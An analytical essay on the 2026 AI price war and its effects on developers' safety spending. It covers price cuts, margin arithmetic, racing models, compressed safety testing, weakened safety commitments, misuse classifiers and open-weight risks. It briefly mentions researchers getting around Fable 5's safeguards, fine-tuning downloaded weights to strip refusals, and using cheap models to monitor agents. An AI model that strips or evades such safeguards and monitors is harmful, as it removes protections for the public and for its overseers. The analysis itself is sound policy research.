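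### The price moves of 2026

According to 赵's *OpenAI正考虑大幅降价 降低Token收费*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 10 June that OpenAI was considering large cuts in its token prices, both to win customers from Anthropic and because it expected Anthropic to cut its own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) added that the talks were at an early stage and OpenAI had not made a decision. These first reports both relied on anonymous sources.

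Willison (2026) quotes the prices OpenAI announced in late June for the three sizes of its new GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI cut two of those prices on 30 July, three weeks after the launch. The table shows the main price moves by OpenAI and by rivals of OpenAI and DeepSeek, in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Date | Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, successor to K2.6 | $0.95 / $4 | $3 / $15 |
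| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest size, by 80% | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle size, by 20% | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 13 August | Google releases Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest size, for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| August | Anthropic cancels a planned rise for Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (planned) | $2 / $10 (kept) |
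| October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |

虎嗅网's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026) is the source for the August price changes, and Puter's *Kimi API Pricing* (2026) is the source for the October one. Companies also compete through discounts, which list prices don't show. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic being strict about discounts for customers who had used up their tokens, which gave OpenAI a chance to be more flexible.

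OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes how Sol helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20% by rewriting some of the low-level programs that run it on its chips. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI did face that pressure, but it was already considering cuts in June, before Moonshot released K3, and it cut Luna's price a day before DeepSeek officially released V4-Flash. 钛媒体 also warns against crediting DeepSeek with every rival's price cut.

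Moonshot raised prices only in a loose sense, because K3 was a new and much larger model and K2.6 stayed on sale at the old price. Moonshot did not close K2.6 to new accounts until 31 October. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and its prices for new input and output were 3.2 and 3.75 times those of K2.6. Moonshot also did not need a low price to attract customers. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked computing capacity.

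Anthropic held out longest. At the start of August, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described it as betting that developers would pay extra for "safety and precision". By 22 September it had released Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about 40% less to use than Opus 5. OpenAI released two GPT-6 models within hours, at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

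### What a price cut takes from research

Suppose a developer charges $100 for usage that costs it $50 to serve. The other $50 pays for research, including safety research, and for sales and administration. If it cuts the price by 20% and nothing else changes, $30 is left, which is 40% less. To get back to $50, it has to sell two thirds more (50 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.67 times as much).

The result depends heavily on the serving cost. The third row of the next table uses OpenAI's average cost of revenue in early 2026, and the fourth uses Anthropic's in the first half of that year. Both rows are calculated as if the company had cut all its prices by 20%.

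| Serving cost per 100 of sales, and price cut | Left before | Left after | Extra volume needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, cut of 20% | 50 | 30 | 67% |
| 50, falling to 40 as the price falls by 20% | 50 | 40 | 25% |
| 61 (OpenAI), cut of 20% | 39 | 19 | 105% |
| 15 (Anthropic), cut of 20% | 85 | 65 | 31% |
| 10, cut of 80% | 90 | 10 | 800% |

In the second row, serving costs fall by the 20% that OpenAI reported. The developer still makes less on each sale, but a quarter more volume makes up for it. The last row is closer to what OpenAI did with Luna. If Luna had cost 50 to serve, a price of 20 would have lost money on every token, and more volume would have increased the loss. OpenAI either serves Luna for less than a fifth of its launch price or accepts a loss to win customers.

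In a podcast remark that Axios quotes, Altman predicted that customers would use OpenAI's models so heavily that the company could pay for training without very high margins. OpenAI's revenue has grown so far, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year, to a rate of about $40 billion a year by September. But revenue can grow while the amount left for research shrinks. About 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, whose prices did not change, so total revenue is weak evidence of whether extra use made up for the API price cuts. Lv (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* that in August OpenAI made text chats with Luna unlimited for users of its free and cheapest plans. Serving those chats adds costs and, for free users, brings in almost no revenue.

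The simple calculation also assumes that sales pay for research, but at OpenAI they pay for only a small part of it. In early 2026 OpenAI spent almost four times its gross profit on research and development, and investors covered the difference. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* that the operating loss grew to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that OpenAI does not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030. Losing a billion dollars of gross profit would not force such a company to cut its safety budget that year. It might do so later if investors lost patience, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while they cut prices. Anthropic is under less immediate pressure, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand in October.

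Managers also decide which work to cut. In the first example, suppose that 30 of the original 50 went on making models more capable, 5 on safety and 15 on everything else. An even cut would leave safety with 3, but protecting capability research in full would use all of the remaining 30 and leave safety with nothing. A developer that believes its next model will decide its future has a strong reason to protect capability research, so a price war is most dangerous for safety when developers are also racing on capability.

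### The race to be first

A race on capability puts pressure on time as well as money, because every week spent testing a finished model gives a rival another week to release first. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known analysis. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

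Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's speed is c − s. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The paper calls e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team is equally happy if a rival wins safely, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

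If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the stable choice for all of them is

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to the team, so this raises its expected payoff by d × es/μ. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and making that win less safe lowers its expected payoff by d/n. Lowering safety stops being worthwhile when es/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula.

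With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it rises to 75%. If the four teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance falls back to 50%. A larger μ makes the race safer because the outcome depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

The paper's most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when every team can see how capable the others are. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, choosing s = lead ÷ e, so it takes almost none when the teams are evenly matched. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

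The model contains no prices, customers or budgets, so it can't be used to show that a price war reduces safety. It also assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release a new AI model every few months and can correct some mistakes. Price competition could even make the race safer. Axios suggests that spending tens of billions on a slightly smarter model may buy only a temporary lead, without lasting power to charge more. If so, coming second is less damaging, which corresponds to a lower e. But a company that fears bankruptcy if it falls behind would have a higher e.

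*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats the same pressure as a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them take their time, but each fears being the only one to do so. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit if everyone does, a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a small gain for anyone who cheats, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. A price war makes the third condition harder to meet, because a developer with thin margins is hurt more by losing customers while it waits.

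Both companies seemed to recognise the problem in September 2026, when Amodei called for developers to slow the most advanced work together and Altman supported him. Nolan points out that the competing releases of 22 September came days later. These were cheaper versions of existing models rather than large advances, so they did not break the proposal's terms. They show that developers can slow competition on capability while speeding up competition on price.

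### Shorter tests and weaker commitments

The clearest reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

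Price played at most a small part in either case. GPT-4o's tests were short because of a launch date that a higher price would not have moved, although the model did launch at half the API price of the one it replaced. For o3, the Financial Times' sources blamed the pressure to release new models before rivals did. OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks earlier, so it was not short of money, and it cut o3's price only in June, long after the tests. OpenAI's defence is partly fair, because automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks. Shorter testing therefore isn't always less testing, but automation doesn't help much with abilities that testers discover only by working with a model for months.

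Some developers' safety policies also take competitors' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision, because Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a risk a rival was already creating.

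Neither provision mentions price, so a rival that charges half as much but has equal safeguards would not trigger them. Price matters indirectly, because safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate requests, and a rival without them can offer a cheaper and more permissive product. The clauses let a developer respond by matching that rival's level of safeguards. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, they also make each team's safety depend openly on its beliefs about the least careful team near the front.

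In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to the capability race, telling TIME that a unilateral commitment made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This was the most important retreat from a safety commitment in the period, but price competition is a poor explanation for it. OpenAI's first reported discussions of a price war came more than three months later, and in the spring Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, according to 凤凰网. Besides the capability race, a possible reason is that Anthropic was about to need far more investment, but no published evidence shows that this was decisive.

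In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its prices had been falling for months, its growth had slowed in the third quarter and it was about to sell shares, so a developer can evidently still delay its models for safety during a price war. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus, filed five weeks earlier, as ruling out any slowdown that rivals did not join.

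It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic had been short of capacity, so it could use chips that were waiting for a training run to serve customers. The pause on releases probably cost more, because Anthropic gave up sales of models it had already paid to train.

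Opus 5.5 is another case in which a lower price came with at least as much attention to safety. Anthropic said the model had undergone its most rigorous alignment testing and that outside groups had also evaluated it. It also applied the safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and misuse in AI development that it had previously used only for its more advanced Fable 5.1. This is Anthropic's own account, and a company lowering its prices has an obvious reason to say that it hasn't cut back elsewhere.

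### The missing line in the accounts

Annual figures for safety spending would answer much of the question of how price competition affects it, but none are available for OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's leaked accounts put all research and development on one line. The published breakdowns of Anthropic's prospectus separate research from the cost of serving customers, but not safety research from other research. Investors couldn't tell from these totals if either company had halved its safety budget during a price war.

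A reported figure for safety spending would have the same weakness as a reported training cost, because the developer would choose what to count. Filters that run on every request belong in the cost of revenue, alignment research belongs in research and development, and a policy team may be part of administration. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests also teaches it to follow ordinary ones, so a developer could count most of post-training as safety spending or almost none of it.

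OpenAI has publicly promised a share of its computing power to safety only once, and the outcome shows why outsiders would want to know the actual share. In July 2023 it pledged to give a new team working on the control of highly capable AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and one of its two leaders, Jan Leike, had resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This happened two years before the 2026 price war, which suggests that a developer's priorities can leave safety work short of chips even when its prices are not under pressure.

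### Safeguards are getting cheaper

Price competition is partly the result of cheaper computation, which also lowers the cost of safety work. The best figures are for Anthropic's misuse classifiers. These are smaller models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and stop exchanges about, for example, making chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

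A year later, Anthropic reported that a new version added only about 1%. A check that needs very little compute uses the calculations Claude has already made while processing an exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more compute. The new version wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

This difference matters to a developer in a price war. In the first example, serving cost 50, and a 20% price cut left 30 after that cost. At 23.7%, the classifiers would cost almost 12, or 40% of the remainder, and a manager looking for savings would quickly notice them. At 1%, they would cost 0.5, or less than 2% of the remainder. Cheaper chips could not have produced this change, because they lower the cost of the model and the classifiers by the same percentage. The reduction came from research on the classifiers themselves, which is an argument for protecting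 that research when margins fall.

Lower token prices help customers and outside testers who use one model to monitor another. Suppose an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol writes 100,000 tokens, which cost $3 at the July price. Having Luna read them all and write a 5,000-token assessment would have cost 13 cents at Luna's launch price, and costs 2.6 cents after the cut. The cut reduces the cost of monitoring from 4% of the agent's output bill to less than 1%. The same saving applies to automated tests that run thousands of conversations and use a model to grade them.

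Cheaper tokens lower the cost of safety work only up to a point. If customers respond to lower prices by running five times as many agents, the total bill for monitoring returns to its earlier level. The people who investigate alarms don't get cheaper, nor do the specialists who can judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous. And if a developer gives testers only a week, cheaper tokens help only to the extent that the tests can run automatically.

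### What customers will pay for

Customers might protect safety spending by paying more for a safer model, as Anthropic hoped. They have reasons to pay for a model that makes few mistakes, keeps data secure and doesn't delete files without permission, because failures of this sort harm them. A developer that neglected this kind of safety to save money would lose sales.

Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people than for those that protect themselves. A software company gains nothing directly when its supplier prevents a stranger from designing a weapon, and the safeguard may interfere with the company's own work. For example, 赵 reports in *AI“世纪IPO之战”* that Anthropic decided to keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The software company Retool never used the model, because almost all its contracts require data to be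 deleted immediately. Anthropic later gave some customers more control over their data. 凤凰网 reports that some users also disliked the model's safety restrictions.

Price mattered to Retool as well. Its chief executive, David Hsu, said the release of GPT-5.6 was the main reason the company moved mostly to OpenAI, and estimated that OpenAI's models cost it about 20% less. Among about 120,000 companies that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. The sample consists mostly of AI start-ups and technology companies, and nobody has measured how much of the shift was due to price, data retention or the quality of the models. These figures are still the best evidence that a safeguard can drive customers away, and a developer losing customers to a cheaper rival will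 find such a safeguard harder to keep.

### Cheap models without the developer's safeguards

A developer's filters work only on its own servers. Moonshot released K3's parameters for download on 27 July, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without Moonshot's monitoring or train it further to remove its refusals. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot considered K3 competitive with Fable 5, and that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that strength until early 2027. The American government had temporarily restricted exports of Fable 5 after researchers found a way around its safeguards.

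The size of K3 limits who can run it privately. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and an H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone fill more than eleven chips. In practice, running K3 takes two eight-chip servers, which would cost about $104 an hour at the November 2026 market rate. Running them for long would be expensive for an individual, but not for a small company or a well-funded criminal group. Smaller open-weight models such as V4-Flash fit on two chips.

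Open weights also put price pressure on developers that keep safeguards. An independent host pays nothing for research and can leave out the filters, so it can charge less than a developer that pays for both. This competition reduces the revenue that funds the developer's safety research. However, open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internal workings without relying on the developer for permission, access or time. That helps safety research in general, but a model that turns out to be dangerous still can't be recalled.

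### Cost claims that speed up rivals

Misleading cost figures can add to the pressure on safety spending even when no price changes. A figure suggesting that a rival built an equal model for a few million dollars makes every lead look small. It also encourages new companies and governments to enter the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If the leader believes its lead is 0.2 when it is really 0.4, it takes half the precautions it could take and still win. More entrants usually raise the risk in the model as well.

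OpenAI's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gives this idea some support. Altman called the model impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The Financial Times' report on shortened tests for o3 came less than three months later. But R1 was a strong model, and OpenAI would probably have responded even if the press had explained that the $5.6 million figure covered only V3's final training run. Nothing published links the shorter tests to DeepSeek's cost figures.

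虎嗅网 wrote in August 2026 that leading Chinese models cost a tenth as much to train as leading foreign ones, but the comparison means little unless both figures count the same training runs. In July, OpenAI announced that Luna beat Fable 5 at nearly 99% lower cost per task, which was true on one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. A reader who took either claim as a general fact would think the race much closer than it may be. Policymakers read these claims too. Gordon expected K3's release to strengthen both the argument for loosening controls on American developers, to keep them ahead, and the argument for tightening restrictions on Chinese ones.

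Askell, Brundage and Hadfield propose correcting false beliefs about competitors as one remedy, and accurate cost figures can help do this. If a rival's model was reported to cost $6 million but required hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, staff and experiments, a developer has less reason to fear many imitators and can spend longer on testing. Accurate figures won't always have this effect. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that a leader becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is evenly matched, and some of the cheap models of 2026 were close behind the leading ones.
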